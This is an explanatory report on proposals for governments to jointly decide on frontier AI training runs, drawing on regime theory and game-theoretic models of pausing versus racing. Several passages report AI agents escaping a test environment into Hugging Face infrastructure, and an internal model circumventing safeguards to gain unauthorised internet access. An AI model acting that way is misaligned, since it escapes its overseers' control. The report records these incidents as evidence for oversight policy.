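# Joint International Control of Frontier AI Training: What Shared Decisions Require

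## What joint control of AI training means

Joint control of frontier AI training means that several governments decide together which of the largest training runs may start, which must pause, and when to raise or end a limit on them. It exists only in proposals, most of them from 2023 to 2026, and many are modeled on the international control of nuclear technology.

### Training runs and their size

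A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training is the computation that repeatedly adjusts these weights until the model's output fits its data and tasks. A frontier training run produces a model at or near the highest capability yet reached. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes runs that last months and use a large part of a company's computing power, so only a few companies can carry them out, and only once or twice a year.

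Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of single arithmetic operations it performs, such as multiplying two numbers. They calculate the total by multiplying the number of chips, their maximum speed, the share of that speed they reach and the length of the run. For example, a hundred thousand chips that can each perform $10^{15}$ operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed for ninety days, perform about $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. A developer can calculate this total before training starts, which makes the measure convenient for a regulator. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-2 took $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and GPT-4 took ten thousand times as much.

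FLOP is a poorer guide to what the finished model can do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, lists the first GPT-4 at $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, with a score of about 126 on its capabilities index. It lists gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at less than a quarter of that computation, with a score near 140. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a developer must report a run, seek approval for it or refrain from it. If nobody lowers the threshold, increasingly capable models will fall below it.

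Governments use computation as a stand-in for risk, although Belfield thinks tying the rules to dangerous capabilities would be more direct. They do so because people often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release, when it may already have done harm or a thief may have taken the weights. Belfield sketches a duty that grows in steps. A company first gives notice of a planned run, later submits a risk assessment, and eventually needs a regulator's approval, as it would for a rocket launch.

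Events in 2026 partly support his view. During an evaluation in July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of their test environment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that this and similar incidents happened in testing, before the systems reached customers, and that nobody can recall weights once they leave a developer's control. A check at release would have come too late to prevent the July incident. It is less clear whether a check before training would have prevented it, since tighter containment during the tests might have been enough.

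Oversight this early is practical because frontier training is hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases a draft treaty on the fact that a frontier run needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can locate and monitor. Belfield estimates that governments would have to deal with only five to ten companies worldwide. He also accepts that the case for early oversight weakens if developers learn to spread a run over many sites or to reach the same result with far fewer operations.

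### Why governments might decide together

A national regulator could do much of this alone. The argument for a joint decision starts with what a single developer or country has reason to consider.

Suppose a developer expects a gain $B$ from a run. With probability $p$ the run leads to a harm of size $L$, of which the developer bears a share $s$ and the rest of the world bears the remainder. Waiting would cost it a further amount $F$, because a rival would overtake it in the meantime. It then has reason to go ahead whenever

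$$B + F > s\,p\,L.$$

Suppose a developer gains 4 from training, stands to lose $F = 3$ by being overtaken, and bears one tenth of an expected harm $pL$ of 50. It compares 4 + 3 = 7 with its 5 share of the harm, and trains. Without a rival, it would compare 4 with 5 and wait. A joint decision changes both sides of the comparison. $F$ shrinks when the same limit binds the rival, and the people who bear the other nine tenths of the harm get a say.

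There is good evidence that developers and officials feel $F$. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September 2026, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the company said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and asked for common standards, so that firms don't fall behind by taking longer over safety. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that "every month counts" against China. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the United States and China alone would last perhaps a couple of years before the next competitor did.

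The size of $F$ is disputed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers gain so much from following American ones, partly by training on the output of American models, that they would otherwise trail by 13 to 14 months instead of 6 to 7. A slower leader would give them less to follow, so on that view the United States could regulate on its own and keep its lead. The article acknowledges that data on how much Chinese models depend on American ones are scarce, and its estimate bears only on $F$. If the United States slowed its own companies, it would still be exposed to harm from training runs elsewhere, over which it had no say. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) includes risks that no single actor can manage among the usual reasons rivals cooperate on strategic technology,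 and cites the November 2024 agreement between the United States and China to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### From acting alone to a joint project

Bucknall and colleagues also distinguish coordination from collaboration by how closely parties work together. Parties coordinate when they acknowledge shared viewpoints, or agree to pursue common goals independently and in parallel. They collaborate when they pursue shared goals jointly, and cooperation covers both. Bucknall and colleagues note that scholars do not agree on these terms, but the distinction helps to separate five arrangements that people often confuse.

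Independent action is at one end of the range. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the step proactive and said that no security incident had prompted it, Business Standard reported. Anthropic can reverse the decision at any time.

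In tacit coordination, parties adjust their conduct to what they expect of one another without an explicit agreement. Despite its name, it falls outside Bucknall and colleagues' definition of coordination, because the parties have not acknowledged or agreed to anything. OpenAI and Anthropic may be an example in AI, since each withholds advanced capabilities from users whose identity it has not verified, under criteria it sets for itself. But both companies may be responding to the same dangers and public pressure without regard to each other. Outsiders can rarely distinguish tacit coordination from such independent responses.

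Parallel public commitments are coordination in the strict sense. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which affirmed a shared intent to guide AI toward good uses but set up no joint effort to act on it. Companies also make such commitments. In September 2026, the heads of the largest American AI firms signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and audits. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the accord gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions.

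A joint decision is a choice that several parties make under an agreed procedure and that binds them all, so each gives up some freedom of action. Joint control is a standing arrangement that governs training runs through such decisions. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most fully worked-out example. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern an agreement that bans training runs above one FLOP threshold and requires approval and monitoring for runs between that threshold and a lower one. The members could change both thresholds later. Each country would still train its own permitted models, but the countries would make decisions and check compliance together. The aim is to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until developers can build it safely. The political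 will for such an agreement does not yet exist, as Scher and colleagues state.

A joint project goes further by merging the work into a single AI development programme that several governments own and direct. Belfield proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies that would carry out frontier training runs at heavily secured sites. He leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase of his plan, and until then the race with China would continue. Such a project might therefore govern less of the world's frontier training than a limit shared by two rivals, even though it involves closer cooperation.

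By December 2026 governments had not gone beyond dialogue and parallel commitments, and no body had joint authority over training runs. The United Nations has a scientific panel and a forum for discussion, and more than 30 countries have urged it to explore whether AI needs a new institution, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*. The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue, according to Berkowitz's (2026) *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Britain wants a "Manchester charter" on human control of AI during its G20 presidency in 2027, but Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي* notes that this is still only a British proposal. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States (it lists Google DeepMind's under Britain as well), with Chinese models seven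 months behind on average and never less than four. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the gap in late November at six to seven months, and possibly nine once tighter chip rules take effect. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University had found near parity, with a performance gap of 2.7 percent, but a small difference in scores can represent months of work.

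### What a regime consists of

Political scientists call standing arrangements among states that have no government above them international regimes. *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) defines a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures that lead the parties active in a field of international affairs to expect the same things of one another. Principles are beliefs about fact, causation and right conduct. Norms are standards of behaviour in the form of rights and obligations, while rules prescribe or forbid specific acts. Decision-making procedures are the prevailing practices for making and carrying out collective choices.

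For AI training, a principle might be the belief that some runs endanger people far beyond the country that hosts them. The matching norm would require each state to get the others' consent before such a run. A FLOP threshold is a rule, and a council vote is a procedure. Krasner treated a change of rules or procedures as a change within a regime, and a change of principles or norms as a change of the regime itself. Members who raise a threshold through the agreed procedure therefore leave the regime intact, but a member that denies any duty to seek consent has rejected the regime, even if it never exceeds the threshold.

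Krasner also distinguished regimes from one-off agreements and from restraint that lasts only while it suits each side. He took an example of such restraint from the security scholar Robert Jervis. The combatants in the Korean War observed limits, such as leaving certain sanctuaries unbombed, but they did so out of short-term calculation, and their behaviour changed when interests and power changed. Krasner's definition allows regimes to be implicit, so tacit coordination may count as one, but only if some sense of obligation underlies it.

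Scholars disagreed from the start about whether regimes have any force of their own. Susan Strange, in the same collection, thought that they collapse easily when bargaining power or perceived national interest shifts. A lead of six or seven months in AI can shift quickly. In Krasner's summary, regimes may matter where separate action leaves everyone worse off than necessary, but cannot matter where each state simply wants to widen the gap between itself and the others. American policy in November 2026 had elements of both situations. In an interview reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. He also praised an understanding between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, that humans must take part in military decisions that use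 AI. Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

### Six requirements for a shared decision

Krasner's definition covers most of what a designer of joint control has to provide. Expectations belong to particular actors and concern a particular area, so the arrangement needs members who decide and a mandate that specifies which training runs they decide about. Governments will make the decisions, but companies do the training, and there may be many of them. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier champions in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China.

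The members' expectations can converge only on facts that are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Private intelligence about a rival's data centre is not common knowledge, however accurate it is. Verification, which means checking a party's declared conduct by means the other parties accept, can turn a claim into something they can all rely on. Published texts also help. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI does not appear in any written statement from the talks, so outsiders have to guess whether both leaders understood it the same way.

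Common expectations are matching beliefs about what each party will do in a given situation. Two governments may both know that a model has passed a danger threshold and still expect different responses. They can agree in advance on a trigger, which is an observable event that starts a set response such as a pause, and on a relaxation condition, which the parties must meet before they raise or lift a limit.

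The members need a decision rule for cases they haven't settled in advance. The rule specifies whose agreement is enough to adopt a decision, and a default outcome applies if they fail to decide. Deadlock favours whoever wants to train if runs may proceed unless the members object, but it favours whoever wants to stop them if runs need approval first.

Krasner's definition includes carrying out collective choices, and for training runs this can be partly technical. Members could make certain chips or weights usable only with a quorum signature, a cryptographic approval that is valid only if a set number of members have signed. Otherwise each government has to enforce the decision on its own companies, and the other members depend on its willingness to do so.

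Joint control also needs provisions for breach and exit, although they are not part of the definition. They are needed because regimes weaken, on Krasner's account, when practice drifts away from the rules, and because no authority above states can make them keep their commitments. For AI, the pressing quantity is breakout time, the time a party that breaks the agreement needs to gain an advantage the others cannot undo. If the other members take longer than that to detect a breach and respond, the threat of a penalty will not restrain a party that expects to win.

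## Deciding whether tacit coordination is enough

Meeting all these requirements could take years of negotiation, so a designer should first check whether developers and governments could restrain themselves without an agreement. That depends mainly on how much a party would gain by racing while the others pause and how soon the others would notice.

### How parties coordinate without an agreement

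The economist Thomas Schelling gives the standard account of tacit coordination in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). He considers a married couple who lose each other in a department store. Neither can simply work out where the other would like to wait, because each will go wherever they expect the other to go. They need a spot that both find obvious and both expect the other to find obvious, which Schelling called a focal point.

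Thomas Schelling tested tacit coordination on informal samples of a few dozen people. When he asked them to name heads or tails and win by matching a partner, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. When he asked where and when they would meet someone in New York City without arranging it beforehand, most picked the information booth at Grand Central Station and nearly all picked noon. He suspected that people chose the station because he had asked the question in New Haven.

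Focal points also help when interests conflict. In one version of the coin game, a match on heads paid player A \$3 and player B \$2, and a match on tails paid the reverse. Yet 16 of 22 A's and 15 of 22 B's chose heads, since a B who chose tails would probably have got nothing. In another game, players acted as two commanders who each wanted as much territory as possible without a clash, and each drew a line on a map. Most players drew it along the river. Among those who didn't, one of the 56 possible pairings matched. Samples this small only suggest a pattern, and *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* treats Schelling's claim as a hypothesis.

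For AI training, a focal point has to be a limit that stands out and has no close competitors. A complete pause is a better focal point than a 30 percent slowdown, and a compute threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP is better than one of $3.7 \times 10^{25}$. (When Schelling asked 41 people to name an amount of money, trying to match one another, all but three named a power of ten.) Other questions have no obvious answer, such as whether a pause covers testing as well as training, or whether it should last six weeks or six months, so two developers could both believe they were honouring the same pause and still do different things.

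Schelling's players had to match each other's choices once, but rivals in an arms race also try to change what the other side does next. Downs and Rocke (1990) studied this as a third path besides war and negotiation in *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control*. They define tacit bargaining as a state's use of actions rather than words to bring about an outcome that, unlike coercion, needs some voluntary cooperation from the other side. Their earlier article, *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, gives the example of a state at war that refrains from using chemical weapons in the hope that its opponent will do the same.

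The article also quotes a 1985 proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin. The United States would take half of its strategic forces out of use, partly by sending submarines to the Antarctic and piling 20 metres of earth over missile silos. It would make the cut permanent if the Soviet Union followed within six weeks. A developer could similarly idle half of its training chips for six weeks.

### Speed, reversal and misreading

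Tacit restraint can start quickly. A chief executive can pause a training run in an afternoon, while an American treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. According to a research grant summary on Grantome, slow progress in formal arms talks prompted interest in tacit bargaining in the 1980s. Some people argued that states could reduce nuclear weapons most effectively outside the talks, for instance by slowing the deployment of new ones.

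Restraint of this kind is also easy to reverse, which makes a first step less risky. Schelling imagined two people who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did. Whoever gave first would risk the whole sum, but if they split the gifts into many small payments, neither would risk more than one payment. Two developers could alternate two-week pauses in the same way, provided each could see what the other was doing. But a rival has little reason to plan around a pause that could end at any time.

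The main weakness of tacit coordination is that others can misread restraint or fail to notice it. A developer that releases nothing for three months may have paused, or it may have had a failed run, a shortage of chips or a model it wants to keep private. States can also see hostility where none was intended. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) recounts the view of Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary when the First World War began, that each side took the other's arms purchases as hostile acts. In his view, this contributed to the arms race and the network of alliances.

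In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson list four sources of uncertainty in arms races, all of which apply to AI. A developer may misrepresent what it is doing, intelligence about its data centres may be incomplete, observers may misinterpret accurate information, and a government that wants restraint may not be able to control its own companies.

*Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* used a simulation to test how well tacit bargaining handles such problems. A state that considers a conciliatory gesture does not know whether its rival will match it, respond cautiously or keep building. Suppose both have been adding 6 units of arms a turn and one cuts its increase to 2. A cautious rival goes halfway and adds 4. The first state then has to judge whether its rival is starting a mutual reduction or trying to keep an advantage. The simulation includes a bias in how states read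 each other's moves. The paper notes that a larger bias would make tacit bargaining almost impossible, and that assuming a smaller one would be historically naive.

### When assurance is enough

Misreading does more damage in some situations than in others. In the 1982 collection that contains Krasner's essay, the political scientist Arthur Stein separated problems of coordination from problems of collaboration. Parties with a coordination problem want to avoid the same bad outcome, like drivers who must all keep to one side of the road. Once they have settled on a side nobody gains by switching, so the arrangement needs little policing. In a collaboration problem everyone gains from restraint, but each party gains more by cheating while the others comply. The parties then need to define cheating and watch for it. (Stein's terms describe kinds of problem, whereas Bucknall and colleagues use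 the same words for how closely parties work together.)

Two developers each choose whether to pause or race. The table gives one developer's payoffs, which illustrate why the difference matters.

| Its own choice | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If the developer expects the other to pause with probability $q$, pausing is worth $4q$ and racing is worth $3q + 2(1-q) = 2 + q$. Pausing is better when $4q > 2 + q$, which means $q > 2/3$. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither developer wants to race against a rival that has paused, so they don't need a threat of punishment, only enough assurance to raise $q$ above $2/3$. If $q$ stays below $2/3$ for both, both will race even though they would prefer a mutual pause.

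*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two players who each prefer that neither arms, but who will arm if they expect the other to. There is a small chance that a player wants to arm regardless, and under some conditions that chance makes an arms race certain. A nervous player arms for fear of meeting such an opponent, which gives a slightly less nervous player a reason to arm, and so on. Talk can prevent this if such players are rare enough, even when it binds nobody and lying carries no penalty. A developer's public statement can therefore do a lot to prevent a race in an assurance game.

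If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the first developer to reach some capability would dominate the market, racing is worth $5q + 2(1-q) = 2 + 3q$. This is more than $4q$, the value of pausing, for any probability $q$. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer races even if it is certain that the other will pause, and both end up with 2 instead of 4. A mutual pause holds only if racing alone carries an expected penalty $e$ greater than 1, so that $5 - e$ is less than 4. If the others detect only half of all breaches, the penalty for a detected breach has to exceed 2.

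Beliefs still matter once a penalty exists. Pausing is now better when

$$q > \frac{2}{1+e}.$$

An expected penalty of 1.1 is barely enough, because each developer must be at least 95 percent sure that the other will cooperate. A penalty of 2 restores the original table, where each must be at least two-thirds sure, and a penalty of 4 lowers the threshold to 40 percent. Enforcement and assurance can therefore partly replace each other, but some enforcement is necessary.

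Rivals can sometimes supply the penalty themselves by racing in return. Suppose the two developers face the prisoner's dilemma every month, and each values a month's payoff at a fraction $\delta$ of the month before. A developer that races alone earns 5 a month until the other notices after $k$ months, and 2 a month from then on. Pausing is at least as good if

$$4 \ge 5(1-\delta^k) + 2\delta^k, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta^k \ge \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

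With $\delta = 0.8$, the pause survives a delay of four months but not of five.

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) doubts that repeated interaction will help sustain cooperation on AI. Repetition sustains cooperation only if the players are patient, the game continues indefinitely and everyone can see everyone else's actions, and Dasdan argues that AI development does not meet these conditions. The evidence includes Russia and Ukraine, which went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international dialogue on governing such weapons. Two countries at war are a poor test of whether rivals at peace can restrain themselves, and the essay is a preliminary working paper. The objection that the game may not continue is harder to dismiss, because if a short lead decided the contest for good, retaliation would come too late to matter.

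A designer can use these results to test whether tacit coordination is enough. It may be, with the help of public statements and visible conduct, if every party would pause once it was confident that the others had. If some party would race even then, the others must be able to notice and respond before its lead becomes permanent. Whether they can depends partly on how fast a secret programme could move. If they cannot, an enforced joint decision is necessary. The test takes the parties' own payoffs as given. Developers that earn more when all race than when all pause have no shared interest in pausing, whatever harm they do to everyone else, so governments would have to restrain them.

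### How danger and timing change the answer

Nobody can measure whether frontier AI is an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, but models can show what the answer depends on. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each choose a speed of development between 0 and 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, representing the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed $g$ between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk does not fall as that firm moves further above it. A firm's profit rises at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and falls at a lower rate $\beta$ with its rival's.

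The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by staying level with the threshold. The result depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous a race starting at the threshold would be.

- If the hazard is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, the firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium.
- If it lies between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, racing and pacing are both stable.
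- If it is above $(1-g)\alpha$, pacing is stable and a general race is not, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 1/2$, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 0.9, so both outcomes are stable. A firm with a small lead could slow down and let its rival catch up, and if both then paced themselves, they would do better than in a race. If the rival kept racing, the leader would earn 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit instead of the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing throughout. That loss is only about 1.5 percent, but the leader will race to avoid it if it expects the rival to keep racing. One firm therefore cannot solve this assurance problem by slowing down on its own.

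An arrangement that relies on self-interest also has to begin early. In the pacing equilibrium, tied firms pause if they are slightly above the threshold and race if they are far above it. Existing models remain dangerous during a pause, so firms whose capabilities are far ahead of safety would have to give up growth for a long time while still exposed to that danger. Self-interest may therefore fail to support a pause when outsiders most want one.

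Hidden progress also weakens pacing. Suppose a firm's internal models become visible only when it deploys them, after a delay $L$. A firm that secretly races can build a lead of $(1-g)L$ before its rival reacts. At moderate hazards, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough, although at high hazards it can survive any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by admitting embedded evaluators, outside experts who track models inside the company. This would make pacing possible in more cases but wouldn't guarantee it, because racing remains an equilibrium at every delay.

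The model simplifies a good deal. It has only two firms, and safety research advances at the same pace whatever they do. The firms count only their own lost profits as the cost of disaster. If they also cared about other people's losses, pacing would be easier to sustain.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a moratorium on superintelligence serves the interests of two rival states. In its model, a state that races gains speed but accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses is completely safe. The key quantity is $C$, the harm from losing control of the technology, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.

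Roussel and colleagues' formulas give two thresholds for $C$ when evenly matched states are in a winner-take-all contest with little technological uncertainty (0.1 on the model's scale). Below about 1.6, both states race (Preemption). Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to (Trust). Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does (Safe Harmony). Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, since neither state can then rely on winning a sprint.

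An unequal contest can produce a fourth world, Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. If the leader would win 95 percent of the time when both took equal care, it pauses however small the cost of losing control. But the laggard races unless $C$ exceeds about 3.9, because the leader's restraint gives it a chance to overtake. The United States, which leads Chinese developers, could be the leader in such a contest. If so, a public American pause would encourage Chinese developers to race, and better communication would not help.

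Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the new government safety institutes. This evidence doesn't show whether any government puts that harm above 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. The 15 percent risk is an assumption drawn from surveys of researchers. In the model, states choose only once, so they cannot retaliate. A state that pauses can also still win the contest safely, which makes pausing more attractive than it would be under an indefinite ban. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

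### What one developer's restraint achieves

A developer considering slowing down alone will want to know how much safer this would make anyone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates this for three laboratories during the takeoff period, which runs from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. Arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three have at stake.

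Delay is useful in the model because it gives safety research time to accumulate. Under a common rule, the laboratories accept a further month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least the monthly discount rate $r$. A laboratory in a race demands a reduction of

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi,$$

where $N$ is the number of laboratories, $\kappa$ is the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's value. With $N = 3$, $r = 0.25$ percent, $\kappa = 0.075$ and $\pi = 0.5$, this comes to about 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the figure under a common rule. The term $Nr$ is larger than $r$ because each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard it adds. It contributes 0.75 points, and competition for the prize contributes the other 7.5.

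| Case in Gan's model | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows to 0.06%, two respond | 35% at the other two | About 20 months at the other two | 57% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

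A laboratory that almost stops its capability research alone therefore achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction that would result if the same limit bound all three. If all three merely promised to observe the limit, each would gain by speeding up again. Safety audits like those in the White House accord do not remove that incentive. If every laboratory raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, they would also race faster, and the risk would fall only to about 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would reduce it to about 4 percent.

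Gan finds one other way to reach the slow pace, which is for every laboratory to publish its capability findings immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and the reason to race would disappear. In practice, companies publish late and selectively, and foreign rivals would read the findings too. But a common rule may raise antitrust objections if companies write it themselves.

These percentages describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the risk from racing is 25 percent instead, a common rule still lowers it to about 4 percent, but the reduction is much smaller. Gan also set the strength of competition so that racing laboratories would devote half their computing power to research, and no level of competition produces that split if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months.

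The most important limit of Gan's model for judging tacit coordination is that each laboratory chooses one research share for the whole period. It cannot slow down, watch its rivals and speed up again if they fail to follow. The 27 percent therefore measures the effect of unconditional restraint. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react to each other, which is why they can sometimes sustain a pause without a rule. A developer that can observe its rivals and makes its restraint conditional on what they do has a better chance than Gan's figure implies.

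### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic's pledge to pause unilaterally was close to the unconditional restraint in Gan's model. The company committed to stop if its safeguards fell short of its AI models' dangers, whether or not rivals did the same. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, as Gan's model would predict for a promise that forces a company out of the contest and removes only part of the danger. Any rival that had relied on the pledge also lost a reason to restrain itself.

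OpenAI paused some training in August, after the Hugging Face attack, and paused more widely in September. These pauses show that a leading developer can stop expensive work at short notice. They are weak evidence of tacit coordination, because OpenAI had reason to regain control of its own systems whether or not anyone responded. Anthropic's six-week delay from November is a better candidate, since no incident prompted it. The delay would be tacit bargaining if Anthropic meant to influence its rivals, and it would have succeeded if one of them slowed down in return.

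The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a July statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask for a pause, and they said every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone.

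Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, but the signatories disagree about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in, according to The Decoder.

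In September, Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" called for slower development of capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, while critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Anthropic also committed to embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. One company moved first and a rival followed, much as Downs and Rocke's theory describes, although both used words as well as actions. But the matched commitment concerned transparency, and making it did not slow either company down.

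Statements of support are hard to interpret. They can raise everyone's confidence enough to make a pause possible in an assurance game, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also praise restraint because it would like the others to slow down. A company would provide much better evidence by opening its internal progress to evaluators and then slowing for as long as its rivals did. The pauses and pledges of 2026 came from American companies, so they are weak evidence of how Chinese developers would respond.

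### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Rival states might also restrain each other with threats instead of trust. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks on the training run and, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. Each state would expect this and so hold back from making such a bid.

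The threat works like the penalty in the prisoner's dilemma, except that one party imposes it without a joint decision. If a rival has a 30 percent chance of cutting the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 1, racing alone is worth 3.8 on average, less than the 4 from a mutual pause. It needs no council or ratification, and it could restrain a state that refuses to negotiate. But the threat can only stop runs, and it gives the parties no way to decide together that a run is safe enough to go ahead.

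The main objection to relying on deterrence is that neither side may know what would provoke an attack. A nuclear launch is a single, visible event, whereas AI capability grows gradually inside data centres, and a better training method may leave no outward sign. A state could miss a dangerous run, or mistake an ordinary one for a bid for dominance and risk war by attacking it. If it waits until it is certain, sabotage may come too late. Two states could reduce these dangers by agreeing which runs would provoke an attack and letting each other check, but they would then need much of the verification and shared procedure that deterrence was supposed to make unnecessary.

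## Choosing the members and what they control

Governments setting up a joint procedure have to decide what it will govern and who will take part. It is better to decide what it will govern first, because that determines which states need to take part. For example, a limit on training has to include every state that could host a large training run, while states that share a laboratory have to be willing to trust one another with its secrets.

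### What the members could control

The lightest mandate is a common limit, such as $10^{26}$ FLOP per training run, that each government enforces on its own companies. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) describes a similar division of labour in the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention of 1998, which relies on national laws and courts while a central inspection system checks that states police their own firms. Under a common limit, governments give up little, trade secrets stay within each country, and the members have only one number to agree on and revise.

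That limit soon becomes too high, though. If developers need a third as much computation each year as the year before for the same result, then after a little over four years a run at the limit will match one that would originally have needed a hundred times as much. The members have to keep lowering the limit, and each cut means renegotiating the agreement. If models trained within the limit show the capabilities it was meant to prevent, the members chose too light a mandate.

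Members could instead approve each large run. A company would submit its plans and a safety case (a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe), and the members would vote. Belfield suggests such cases for national regulators, who already require them for nuclear power plants. The World Bank has a comparable procedure for loans, in which specialists negotiate each loan and a central body of members then approves it. By Belfield's figures, five to ten companies would each do one or two frontier runs a year, so a council would make 5 to 20 decisions annually, which is a manageable load.

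If the council approves training runs case by case, it can distinguish a well-contained run from a careless one of the same size. But it has to see the plans, so rivals would learn about each other's methods and timetables. A member could also vote against a run merely to hold back a competitor. If members start voting along national lines, or developers wait months for an answer, companies will press their governments to leave.

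The most demanding mandate is a joint project combined with a ban on rival runs. It does the most to end the race, since no other developer may lawfully train at the frontier and any large run that inspectors find elsewhere is a breach. Without the ban, the project would be just another competitor. The members also have to agree on a site, staff, a research plan, security and the division of profits. If they keep national teams in reserve, they probably expect the project to fail, and their preparations make failure more likely.

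### Two powers, a coalition or all states

The United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). An agreement between the United States and China would therefore cover about 90 percent of it and require only one negotiation. Scher and colleagues would build their coalition around these two countries. A pause by only the United States and China might last just a couple of years, so they would have to use that time to bring in others. Chips and researchers moving to a third country would be an early sign that the two countries had waited too long.

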